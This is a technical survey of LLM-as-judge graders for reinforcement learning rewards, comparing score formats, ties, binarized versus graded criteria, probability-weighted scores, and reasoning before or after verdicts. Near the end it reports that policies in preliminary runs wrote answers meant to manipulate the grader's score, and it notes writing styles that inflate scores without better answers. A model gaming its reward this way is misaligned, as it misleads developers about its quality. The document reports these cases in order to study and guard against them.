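The table shows results for the three one-at-a-time formats with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the grader. GPT-4's existing scores for the answers were the reference for quality. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. The fourth column shows how often the grader's top choice was an answer GPT-4 had scored highest. Choosing at random would do this 35.7% of the time.

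| Format | τ_b | τ_a | Top choice matches GPT-4's | Prompts with a tied top score | Effective levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% | 78% | 2.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% | 60% | 4.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% | 45% | 7.0 |

The two versions of Kendall's τ rank the formats in opposite orders because they treat ties differently. Both add one for each pair of answers to a prompt that the grader orders correctly, subtract one for each pair it reverses, and add nothing for a tie. τ_a then divides the total by the number of pairs, while τ_b divides it by a smaller number when there are ties, so a tie lowers τ_b less than τ_a.

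Suppose the true order of three answers is a, b, c, and a grader accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two pairs correctly and ties the third, so τ_a is 2/3, or 0.67, and τ_b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. But a developer who wants the single best answer must choose between a and b at random and will be wrong half the time, and group-relative training can't favour either of them. A tied pair is useless for both purposes, and it adds nothing to τ_a.

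Accept-or-reject was the worst of these three formats with every grader, and 0–100 was the best, as measured by both τ_a and the top choice. But the reference was another model's numerical score, which may have favoured the numerical formats, and nobody checked the rankings against human judgments.

Both comparison formats gave a lower τ_a than a 1–5 rating, partly because of position bias. When the grader compared every pair of answers, the prompt always showed the two in their listed order. With four answers to choose from, DeepSeek picked the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron, another of the graders, picked the first-listed one 67.5% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be about 25%.

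### How many levels a scale really has

A scale of 0 to 100 has about twenty times as many scores as a scale of 1 to 5, but graders leave most of them unused. In the study by Gondara and colleagues, the three graders each gave only 33 to 37 different scores across the whole pool. Depending on the grader, 74.7% to 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five, and DeepSeek gave 70.2% of the answers a score of 45, 65, 75 or 85.

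Counting the different scores still exaggerates the resolution, because a score that the grader gave twice counts as much as one it gave 3,791 times. The effective number of levels corrects for this:

effective levels = 1 / (sum over all scores of the squared share of answers with that score)

The sum of the squared shares of answers that get each score is the probability that two answers drawn at random have the same score. One divided by this probability is the grader's effective number of levels. A grader that uses ten scores equally often has a tie probability of 0.1 and therefore ten effective levels. A grader that gives 85 to half the answers and 75 to the other half has two effective levels, however many scores the scale allows.

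By this formula, the 0–100 scale had between 7.0 and 9.9 effective levels. By a related formula based on entropy, which gives more weight to rare scores, it had between 9 and 12. The 1–5 scale had between 3 and 4.5 by either formula. So the 0–100 scale has two to three times the resolution of the 1–5 scale, a much smaller gain than its length suggests.

In practice, a coarser format leaves more ties for the highest score. Accept-or-reject left the highest score tied in 77% to 78% of prompts, compared with 60% to 66% for the 1–5 scale and 40% to 47% for 0–100. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability and the grader for 0.4%, so switching to a better model won't remove the ties. Part of the format's effect is arithmetic, since two verdicts can't tie less than half of the time.

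In group-relative training with eight answers per question, a single pass-or-fail verdict leaves at least 12 of the 28 pairs tied, because the most even split is four and four. Rubrics are less affected because their verdicts are summed. Seven yes-or-no criteria allow eight different totals if weighted equally and up to 128 if not. In Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiments on batching, true-or-false verdicts on separate criteria left between 26% and 38% of pairs tied. Coarse labels therefore do the most harm when a single verdict is the whole reward.

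### Which format trains the better model

The differences in ranking and ties nearly disappeared once Gondara and colleagues trained on the selected data. They used DeepSeek's scores to keep 10%, 25% or 50% of the prompts, each with its best answer, and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each selection. Including three repeats and comparison sets chosen at random or by length, they trained 66 models. For 300 new prompts, four other language models then compared each trained model's answers with the best existing answers.

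At the 50% selection size, selecting data by a grader's 1–5 ratings raised the win rate over random selection by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the evaluator model. But no format beat another under more than one of the four evaluators. The formats chose mostly different answers, with an average overlap of 2% at the smallest selection size and 15% at the largest, so many different selections from this pool seem to be good enough.

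That doesn't show the formats are equivalent. Accept-or-reject labels scored below the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of evaluator and selection size, and below the 0–100 scale in 11 of them. Those comparisons are not independent, since four evaluators judged the same models, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.03 to 0.05 in win rate. The results are equally consistent with a small disadvantage for accept-or-reject labels and with no disadvantage.

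Data selection also differs from reinforcement learning in that a selector uses each score once, to choose among existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers for the grader to score, so giving the same score to answers of different quality can weaken the training signal at every update.

Zhang and colleagues compared the formats in reinforcement learning. Their grader marked each rubric criterion true or false in one format and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other, where 10 meant fully satisfied and 1 to 9 meant partially satisfied. The table gives the policies' test scores, with the score for true-or-false grading before each arrow and the score for ratings after it.

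| Policy | Grader | HealthBench | Held-out medicine | ResearchQA | Held-out science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140 → 0.139 | 0.266 → 0.255 | 0.371 → 0.400 | 0.302 → 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158 → 0.164 | 0.280 → 0.285 | 0.383 → 0.402 | 0.334 → 0.349 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260 → 0.252 | 0.313 → 0.315 | 0.558 → 0.555 | 0.516 → 0.505 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261 → 0.269 | 0.321 → 0.326 | 0.557 → 0.589 | 0.522 → 0.520 |

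Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, they did better in seven of eight, by an average of 0.011, but with the small grader they did better in only three. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The 0.400 in the first row, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.071.

With GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and subject, as measured by agreement with three stronger models. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating one point away from the reference still counts as 90% correct. However, the ratings lowered the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, and the share of groups with no training signal in seven. Ratings can be more useful to the policy even when they are slightly less accurate, because they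 separate answers that the verdicts would tie.

The true-or-false prompt asked for an explanation and then the verdict, but the rating prompt, as printed, lists the score first. This difference in order may account for some of the ratings' advantage or some of their losses. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on true-or-false verdicts given before the explanation, which are a closer match to the ratings. Against those verdicts, ratings won seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader but lost all eight with the small grader. These results therefore favor finer ratings only with the stronger grader, possibly because a small model can judge whether a criterion is met but not how nearly.

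In a check with a larger policy and grader, both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ratings did better in three of four tests. The check compared each policy's best score across several checkpoints, which makes small differences less reliable.

### What a pass or a fail hides

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to keep more than two grades. Suppose each answer has a hidden score on a criterion, and the grader reports a pass whenever that score is above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 6, four answers with hidden scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4 get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If every answer's distance from the cutoff doubles, the scores become 10, 8, 4 and 2. The good answers are now better and the bad ones worse, but the rewards are the same because no answer has crossed the cutoff.

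A second cutoff at 4.5 makes the change show up in the rewards. Answers between the two cutoffs are labeled partly met and get 0.5. The original answers then get 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the stretched ones get 1, 1, 0 and 0.

The same holds for whole distributions. If the hidden scores follow a bell curve and 84% of answers pass, the average must be one standard deviation above the cutoff. The average could be 7 with a standard deviation of 1, or 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and collecting more pass-or-fail verdicts at that cutoff can't show which. Adding the second cutoff, 4.5, can, because 99.4% of scores are above it in the first case and 96.0% in the second. Cole proves that, with bell-shaped scores, two fixed cutoffs always remove this ambiguity, even when the verdicts on several criteria are considered together. If a criterion in the rubric is binary, the ambiguity remains for that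 criterion.

Cole tested the effect on answers to mathematics and college-level science problems. Qwen3.5-27B had graded the answers on seven criteria, with three grades for each. Cole stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases across the two task sets. None of the changes showed up in the binary verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test given both distributions detected each change at least 96.5% of the time.

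On this basis, Cole recommends at least three grades, such as fully met, partly met and not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The bicarbonate example shows how this helps training. The riskier, full-dose answer half met a criterion worth 3 points, and under pass/fail grading that criterion decided whether it outscored the cautious answer. With half credit it earns 8.5 points, which is less than the cautious answer's minimum of 9.

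Adding grades also has drawbacks. The argument holds only if each cutoff stays fixed, but in Cole's data the cutoffs drifted during training. The middle grade also has to be common enough to measure. It made up about 17% of verdicts overall but only 7% on one criterion, and more grades would leave fewer answers in each.

Cole states that finer grades can't distinguish better answers from a learned writing style that raises the grader's score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion responds to general quality. In one constructed case, two policies had identical grades throughout, but their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. A continuous score wouldn't separate them either, so a developer needs evidence from outside the grader.

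The theory fits some tasks better than others. Cole modelled ordinary progress as a rise in one shared quality that improves results on all the criteria together. This model predicted later grades in mathematics and science better than assuming no change, but it did worse than that assumption on HealthBench, perhaps because medical answers improve on some criteria and not on others. The tests with stretched scores also left out HealthBench, which is a serious gap because medical advice is the kind of task for which developers write rubrics. The basic observation about a single cutoff doesn't depend on the model and applies everywhere, but Cole's account of what remains hidden after adding a third grade may not carry over to such tasks.

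Cole's recommendation also rests on what can be learned from the grades, not on evidence of better policies. The training runs weighted the criteria differently, but none compared two grades with three. Searches found no policy that had drifted into the hidden changes on its own.

At least one developer has instead merged grades. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on training an agent to write research reports, describes a grader with three grades, which the developers then reduced to two. Strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other grades, and the developers wanted a cleaner signal. However, merging grades helps with only some disagreements. If "partially satisfied" counts as a fail, a dispute between it and the lowest grade no longer affects the reward, but a dispute between it and the highest grade now changes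 the reward by a full point instead of half a point. Whether two grades are less noisy than three therefore depends on which disputes are more common, which a developer can check by counting them in a sample that people have graded.

### When the code reads the probabilities instead

Much of the evidence against binary labels applies only when the reward uses the grader's written verdict and ignores the probabilities behind it. Gondara and colleagues point out that their results on ties and effective levels describe each format combined with the rule of taking the most likely token. If the software instead computed an expected score from the token probabilities, even accept-or-reject labels would give an almost continuous reward, and most ties would disappear. The same is true of the ties that ratings broke for Zhang and colleagues, and breaking those ties is the most likely reason that ratings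 trained better policies.

Cole's argument is also weaker here, because a half-right answer may get a higher probability of "met" than a useless one. But as the tests of yes-or-no probabilities showed, confidence is a poor measure of degree and tends to cluster near 0 and 1. The effect of an odd scale would probably remain, since a grader that tends to give round numbers will also put most of its probability on them. An expected score also can't reveal a writing style that raises the grader's scores on every criterion.

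Su and colleagues compared two ways of turning a grader's binary label into a reward for reinforcement learning. The grader compared the last step of each solution with a reference answer and gave a verdict of 1 or 0. The reward was either that verdict or a "soft" value taken from the verdict's probability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, and the graders were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7B model trained to imitate it. The table gives accuracy on college questions from many subjects for three training algorithms. The number before each arrow is the accuracy with the binary reward, and the number after it is the accuracy with the soft reward.

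| Algorithm | 72B grader | 7B grader |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 26.6% → 30.3% | 27.3% → 31.2% |
| RLOO | 28.4% → 30.6% | 28.1% → 30.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.3% → 28.8% | 29.1% → 29.0% |

The soft reward helped with two of the three algorithms. It mostly helped where the binary reward had done badly, so the best results with the 72B grader were nearly the same, at 30.3% for binary rewards and 30.6% for soft ones. On mathematics, the two rewards gave results within a percentage point of each other in every comparison, probably because the grader was nearly certain whether an answer matched the reference. The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, and the 72B model also graded the test.

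A finer reward can do worse than a binary one if it measures the wrong thing. Su and colleagues also replaced the graders with simple rules. One rule gave 1 if the reference answer appeared in the response and 0 otherwise, and the other gave a fraction based on how many words the two had in common. The fraction did worse with every algorithm, by 10 to 16 points in mathematics, presumably because a correct answer loses credit for every extra word.

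Averaging over labels doesn't reliably bring a grader closer to people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted label and write no text. On seven sets of answers that people had rated, they compared the most likely label with the expected level, which is the probability-weighted average of the labels, rounded to the nearest label. With one classifier, Jev, the expected level matched the human label significantly more often on four sets and never significantly less often. With the other, Perplexity's Decider, it was better on two sets and worse on two. The two versions also differed in whether the classifier could reply that it was unable to assess the answer. Because rounding removes the small differences that break ties, the test is weak evidence of how well expected levels would rank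 a group of answers.

### What labels make easier

Most of the practical case for labels is that a developer can test their definitions before any grader uses them, which ties and test scores don't measure. The developer can define what "partly met" requires and see whether two experts using that definition agree on twenty answers. If they don't, the definition needs work. If two experts instead score an answer 73 and 80 out of 100, they may disagree about its quality or may just use the scale differently.

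Labels also make a training run easier to inspect. If the average reward rises because the share of answers labeled as meeting "recommends seeing a doctor" went from 40% to 90%, a developer can read some of those answers and check. If the average score rises from 71 to 78, the developer can't tell from the score which change in the answers to check. The grader's explanations are also more useful with labels. Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether the grader's written explanation supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, explanations supported true-or-false verdicts more often than ratings. An explanation that names a missing element justifies "false", but it rarely shows why the score should be 6 and not 4.

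The largest advantage of labels may be that people can give verdicts in the same categories, and comparing the two shows what kind of mistake a grader makes. On one of the sets used by Rao and Callison-Burch, which consists of essays by language learners, human raters matched each other's level 51.4% of the time. Three language-model graders matched the human level on only 14.1% to 29.8% of verdicts, and they placed the essays lower on average. This may reflect conventions that the raters knew but the written rubric left out. If so, a developer could fix the problem by editing the definitions.

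On another set, ratings of assistants' replies, the same three graders matched the human label between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time, all less often than the 60.0% that would have come from giving every reply the same label. This baseline is easy to compute for labels. The graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets, so checking them only against each other would have made them look better than they were.

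A label can have more than two levels. Gondara and colleagues used a 1–5 scale with a name for every point. It ranked answers better than accept-or-reject with all three graders, and it recovered much of the resolution of the 0–100 scale. Using three to five defined levels per criterion preserves most of the ease of checking labels. If the grader's probabilities are available and reasonably calibrated, the expected value of those levels can break the remaining ties.

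## What reasoning before the verdict does to the score

An expected score can break ties only if the grader's probabilities are spread over several scores. When a grader writes out its reasoning before the verdict, that reasoning usually leads it to put nearly all the probability on one score, so the expected score is almost the same as the written one. Reasoning can still be useful, because a grader that works through a calculation catches errors that it would miss in a quick verdict.

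### How one argument narrows the score

A language model writes a chain of thought one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Answer C from the earlier example is excellent if its surprising claim is true and worthless if the claim is false. Suppose the grader can't tell which. It could start by accepting the claim or by doubting it, but it has to do one or the other. If it first writes that the claim is unsupported, the next few sentences will probably add reasons for doubt. The score then follows a paragraph of criticism, which a 5 would contradict.

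Suppose 60% of the possible chains accept the claim and end with a 97% probability on 5 and 3% on 4. The other 40% reject it and end with 97% on 1 and 3% on 2. The grader's overall probability for any score is

p(score) = sum over all chains of p(chain) × p(score | chain)

where p(score | chain) is the probability of that score once the grader has written that chain. Over all chains, the expected score is 3.39, almost the same as C's 3.40 without reasoning. But one call shows p(score | chain) for one chain only, so the code sees an expected score of either 4.97 or 1.03. More than 99% of the variance comes from which chain the grader happens to write, and less than 1% is still visible in the probabilities of the score token.

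Narrow probabilities are sometimes justified. If C's claim were a sum that the grader could check, nearly every chain might do the calculation and reach the same verdict, and the reasoning would have removed the uncertainty instead of hiding it. The developer can't tell these two cases apart from a single call and has to rerun the grader at a temperature above zero. At zero, the grader writes the same chain every time, so C would get a 5 on every call.

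### Averaging several reasoned verdicts

Averaging the scores from separate chains recovers the hidden uncertainty, but it takes many chains. Suppose answer C gets a 5 from 60% of its chains and a 1 from the rest, for an average of 3.4. A steadier answer, D, gets a 4 from 80% of its chains and a 3 from the rest, for an average of 3.8. The table shows how often C still gets the higher score.

| Calls per answer | C scores higher | Tie | Calls for a group of eight |
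|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| 4 | 33% | 14% | 32 |
| 16 | 20% | 4% | 128 |
| 100 | 2% | under 1% | 800 |

With one call each, the worse answer usually gets the higher score. C is an extreme case. A few calls are enough when most chains agree, but averaging does not remove any bias the chains share.

DeepSeek built this kind of averaging into a grader described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). The grader writes its own principles for each question, uses them to criticise the answers, and then scores the answers. DeepSeek runs the grader several times and adds up the scores. A second model can discard the weaker samples before the scores are added.

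A developer can use less compute by estimating how far to trust a single verdict. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does this with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the grader's internal activations. The probe's confidence matched the grader's accuracy much better than confidence stated in words or estimated from repeated calls, and the probe took about a tenth of the compute. It doesn't supply the missing average, but a developer could use it to decide which verdicts to repeat.

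### A brief explanation before the score

Wang and colleagues compared the mean of the grader's probability distribution over scores with the most likely score, both with and without reasoning. One prompt asked for a brief explanation before the score, and the other asked for the score alone. When they used the mean, the graders did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, which covered four graders, two scoring formats and five sets of questions.

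Reasoning narrowed the probabilities, as expected from the mechanism. On RewardBench, it reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original scale of 1 to 9. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when graders scored one answer at a time. The number before each arrow is the accuracy with reasoning, and the number after it is the accuracy without.

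| Grader | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the grade was the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most likely score. So the explanation lowered accuracy mainly by removing information from the graders' score probabilities. It slightly helped GPT-4o when the code used only the written score.

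By contrast, reasoning helped in most cases when the grader had to name the better of two answers, and small graders did poorly without it. Prometheus chose correctly on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and 33.4% without, which is worse than random guessing. Wang and colleagues think comparing two answers is harder for a weak model than scoring one, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the probabilities. Reasoning also made severe position bias more common in these comparisons.

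All four graders were general-purpose or grading models from 2024, told to give brief explanations. Wang and colleagues used one prompt per format and one chain of reasoning per verdict, always taking the most likely token. They did not try averaging over many chains.

Newer models trained to reason show the same narrowing more strongly. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had such models rate emotion on a scale of 1 to 5 and measured how much of the probability on those five numbers went to the most likely one. With reasoning switched on, the share was typically very close to 100% in all three reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With reasoning off or at its minimum, the probabilities were more spread out. Rating emotion is a different task from grading answers, but both end with the model choosing one number after a chain of thought. When a grader's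 probabilities are this concentrated, the expected score from one call is effectively the written score, with the same ties.

### Graders trained to reason

The case for reasoning is much stronger with these newer models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta et al., 2025) tested small models from the Qwen3 family, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The graders picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy for the largest model tested, which has four billion parameters. The middle columns show its accuracy without reasoning but with a rubric, or with a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

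| Questions | No reasoning | With a rubric | With a reference | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning added 10.5 points on average for 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation. Combining three verdicts given without reasoning took more computation and added less than two points in any category. On safety, however, a rubric did better than reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety grading depending on specific rules, which a model can't work out by reasoning more. Reasoning also wasn't enough for the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters and stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

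Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning improved grading most on mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made grading worse. In the individual cases they read, reasoning helped when the grader had steps to check and was redundant when the better answer was obvious. It sometimes did harm because the grader widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

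Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a grader to reason before it judges, as with J1, a grader from 2025. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, credit such work with better reasoning and less bias, but point out that a model reasoning only in words still makes mistakes in exact computation. Their grader can write and run Python code, for example to count the words in an answer that has a length limit. Across seven benchmarks, it beat strong reasoning graders by up to 6.4% when scoring answers one at a time and up to 7.7% when comparing two. A version with eight billion parameters reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance at choosing the best answer from a list.

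These results don't really contradict those of Wang and colleagues. The two Qwen3 studies tested comparisons, where Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning usually helped. They also used only the written verdict, so any effect of reasoning on the verdict's probabilities didn't matter. Their models had learned to reason at length, while the 2024 graders wrote a short explanation. Group-relative training usually needs a separate score for each answer, and there is less evidence about how reasoning affects those scores. The results of Xu and colleagues are the most relevant, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the baselines were also reasoning graders and Xu and colleagues' own grader had a code tool.

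Reasoning may also protect a grader from some distractions. Jayarao and colleagues added misleading remarks to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, or a sentence about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. Across all their bias tests, the four-billion-parameter model kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, it did so 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without.

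Researchers already knew all of those biases from ordinary graders. A test built around them can't detect a bias that arises in the reasoning itself, such as the habit of widening the question. One earlier result may be another example of such a bias. When Lee and colleagues told graders to follow a reference that contradicted common knowledge, asking GPT-4o to reason first made it overrule the reference more often, because it could use the chain of thought to justify ignoring the instruction.

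### Does reasoning make verdicts more consistent?

If reasoning commits a grader to a different argument on each call, it should also make the grader's verdicts contradict each other more often. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 13 models, 650 questions and six answers per question. Every grader compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. One measure was the share of pairs whose verdict changed when the order was reversed. Another was the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make them all fit one ranking.

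The test has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, which is much closer to reinforcement learning. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones.

Feng and colleagues then told the graders to give the verdict without an explanation. They report that this made consistency worse on both versions, but the hard results are close to an even split. On the easy pairs, 10 of the 13 graders changed their verdicts more often without explanations. On the hard pairs, only seven did, and the other six became more consistent. The effects also varied a great deal in size:

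| Grader, hard pairs | Changed verdicts, with explanation | Changed verdicts, without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they begin their visible reply, so for them the experiment probably removed the explanation but not the reasoning. Across the 13 graders, those that changed their verdicts more often also tended to make more mistakes on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee it, since a grader that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself.

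The graders also scored each answer on its own, which bears more directly on rewards. Feng and colleagues checked whether the higher-scoring answer was the one the same grader preferred in a direct comparison. On the hard pairs, even the best grader's scores and comparisons agreed only about 42% of the time. For nine of the 13 graders, the two agreed more often without explanations, although the difference was negligible for GPT-5 Chat. When answers are as similar as those in a training group, an explanation may therefore add as much noise to the score as useful information.

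Some of the noise arises because the grader chooses its criteria again each time it reasons. It might weigh accuracy most heavily in one comparison and completeness in the next. Feng and colleagues had graders write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair, which reduced changed verdicts by 16.1%. Asking GPT-OSS-120B to reason for longer also helped, but less. A rubric also lets the grader do this part of the reasoning once per question instead of once per answer. A grader with a fixed rubric could give its score immediately and keep its probabilities spread out, though Feng and colleagues did not test that combination in training.

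Combining graders helped more reliably when they worked separately. A panel of three weaker models, each judging alone, changed its verdict on 11.6% of the easy pairs, compared with 13.3% for its best member. When copies of Qwen3 4B debated the answers before deciding, the share of easy pairs with changed verdicts rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. Debate also made Qwen3 30B less consistent on the easy pairs, but on the hard pairs it cut changed verdicts from 64.9% to 51.8%. In a debate, one bad argument can influence every verdict, and averaging works only if the errors are at least partly independent.

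### Verdict first, critique after

A grader can also write its reasoning after the verdict, where it can't affect the score. In experiments with rubric rewards, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with three graders: one that wrote a short critique of the answer and then a true-or-false verdict, one that gave the verdict and then the critique, and one that gave only the verdict. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings. The table averages the test scores of both policies on all four tests.

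| Grader used in training | Critique first | No critique | Critique after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |

Almost all of the benefit came with the small grader, for which putting the critique after the verdict was best or tied for best in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B it was best or tied in four of eight, and the averages hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader's critique is often wrong and then biases the verdict. The same commitment to one argument narrows a score. GPT-OSS-20B writes better critiques, and because it is a reasoning model, it may also think before writing either part.

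The rewards from the small grader fit this explanation. Critique-first grading left fewer ties than the other two versions in all four combinations of policy and subject. For Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, 26.3% of pairs tied when the critique came before the verdict and 33.6% when it came after. The policies still came out worse, although fewer ties should have helped. Some of the extra differences between answers were probably noise from whichever critique the grader happened to write, and a difference in the wrong direction does more damage than a tie.

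A critique after the verdict did better than no critique by 0.010, which is harder to explain because the grader had already fixed its verdict when it began the critique. Being asked for a justification may change how the model chooses its verdict, or the difference may be chance. In a check with a seven-billion-parameter policy and grader, the critique-after version scored higher than critique-first on three tests by 0.009 or less and lower on the fourth by 0.035. The order of the critique and verdict is therefore worth testing with a small grader and probably matters little with a strong one.

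### Whether a critique explains the verdict

Developers read critiques to find out why an answer got its score, and a critique written after the verdict is poor evidence of that. Once the grader has written "false", its critique will name something missing from the answer, whether or not that led to the verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before it in seven of eight settings, but a critique can support a verdict without describing how the grader reached it.

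A critique written before the verdict can influence it, but may still leave out what mattered most. A grader that favours long answers could write three sensible remarks about accuracy and then give the longer answer a higher score. One way to check whether the verdict depends on the critique is to edit the critique and have the grader continue from the edited text. If the edit adds a claim that the answer omits a required warning and the verdict stays the same, the verdict doesn't depend on that claim.

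When the grader writes its critique after the verdict, Wang and colleagues suggest generating several critiques, each following a different verdict. If the grader can argue as convincingly for "met" as for "not met", neither critique is a reason to trust the verdict. Critiques are still useful for finding faults in the grader's prompt. If one complains about a missing citation that no criterion asked for, the developer learns something about the grader, even if that complaint didn't affect the verdict.

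### Running a reasoning grader during training

The extra computation looks modest in Jayarao and colleagues' figures, partly because a grader has to read the question and the answers whether or not it reasons. But a model can read a prompt in parallel, while it has to write its reasoning one token at a time, so the delay can grow more than the computation does. Grading each criterion in a separate call multiplies the reasoning tokens. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria per question, and 300 tokens of reasoning per call, the grader writes 36,000 tokens, while the policy writes only 8,000 if its answers average 500 tokens. Averaging four verdicts per criterion would raise the grader's total to 144,000.

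*Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes saving money by having a second model, called a router, decide which cases need reasoning. The router learns to maximise accuracy within a budget. The cases it handles later may differ from those it was trained on, so its training gives extra weight to examples where its choices led to wrong verdicts or high costs. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy's answers change as it improves. A developer should also route each question only once, so that all the answers to it are graded with reasoning or all without. Otherwise, if the grader is stricter when it reasons, the answers it reasons about would lose reward relative to others in the same group, even if they were no worse.

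Long reasoning also creates more ways for a call to fail. The grader may reach its output limit before giving a verdict, or put the score in a sentence that the parsing code can't read. Recording such failures as 0 would penalise the answers that are hardest to grade, which may well include the most ambitious ones. Xu and colleagues addressed this when training the grader. A correct verdict received the full reward of 1 only if the output followed the required format and the grader's code ran without errors, within a limit of three runs. Otherwise it received 0.1. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the grader also had to answer without running code, so that it learned not to use the tool where it wasn't needed.

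Some commercial reasoning models don't let the customer set the temperature, and many don't return token probabilities. The lack of probabilities matters little, because after a chain of thought nearly all the probability is on one score. The fixed temperature matters more when averaging scores, because it determines how often the model produces less likely arguments. Jayarao and colleagues ran Qwen3's reasoning mode at the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6, which favours the most likely arguments more than a temperature of 1 would. This choice may make little difference in practice. When Feng and colleagues varied the temperature of two Qwen3 graders from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of changed verdicts moved by no more than about one percentage point.

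## Training a policy against a reasoning grader

Most tests of reasoning graders use a fixed set of answers, so they don't show what happens to a policy trained against a reasoning grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained graders with and without reasoning, used them to reward the same three policies, and had a stronger model check the results.

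### One reference grader and its smaller copies

The stronger model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with a visible chain of thought. It served as the reference grader. Its scores on a large set of answers became the training labels for the smaller graders, and it later scored the policies that those graders had trained. The comparison is fair because the graders and the policies had the same target. But the reference grader was not independent of the reward, because the graders that supplied the reward were trained on its scores.

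The grader gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Its prompt put precise instruction-following first, then qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The prompt also included a rule to treat any answer written to manipulate the score as very poor. Liu and colleagues added that rule because policies in their preliminary runs had produced such answers.

The labels covered about 164,000 examples from a public collection of preference data, with answers by many different models. The smaller graders were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning graders learned to output the score directly. The reasoning graders, which went up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought as well as its scores, a method called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

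reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference grader's score)² / 81

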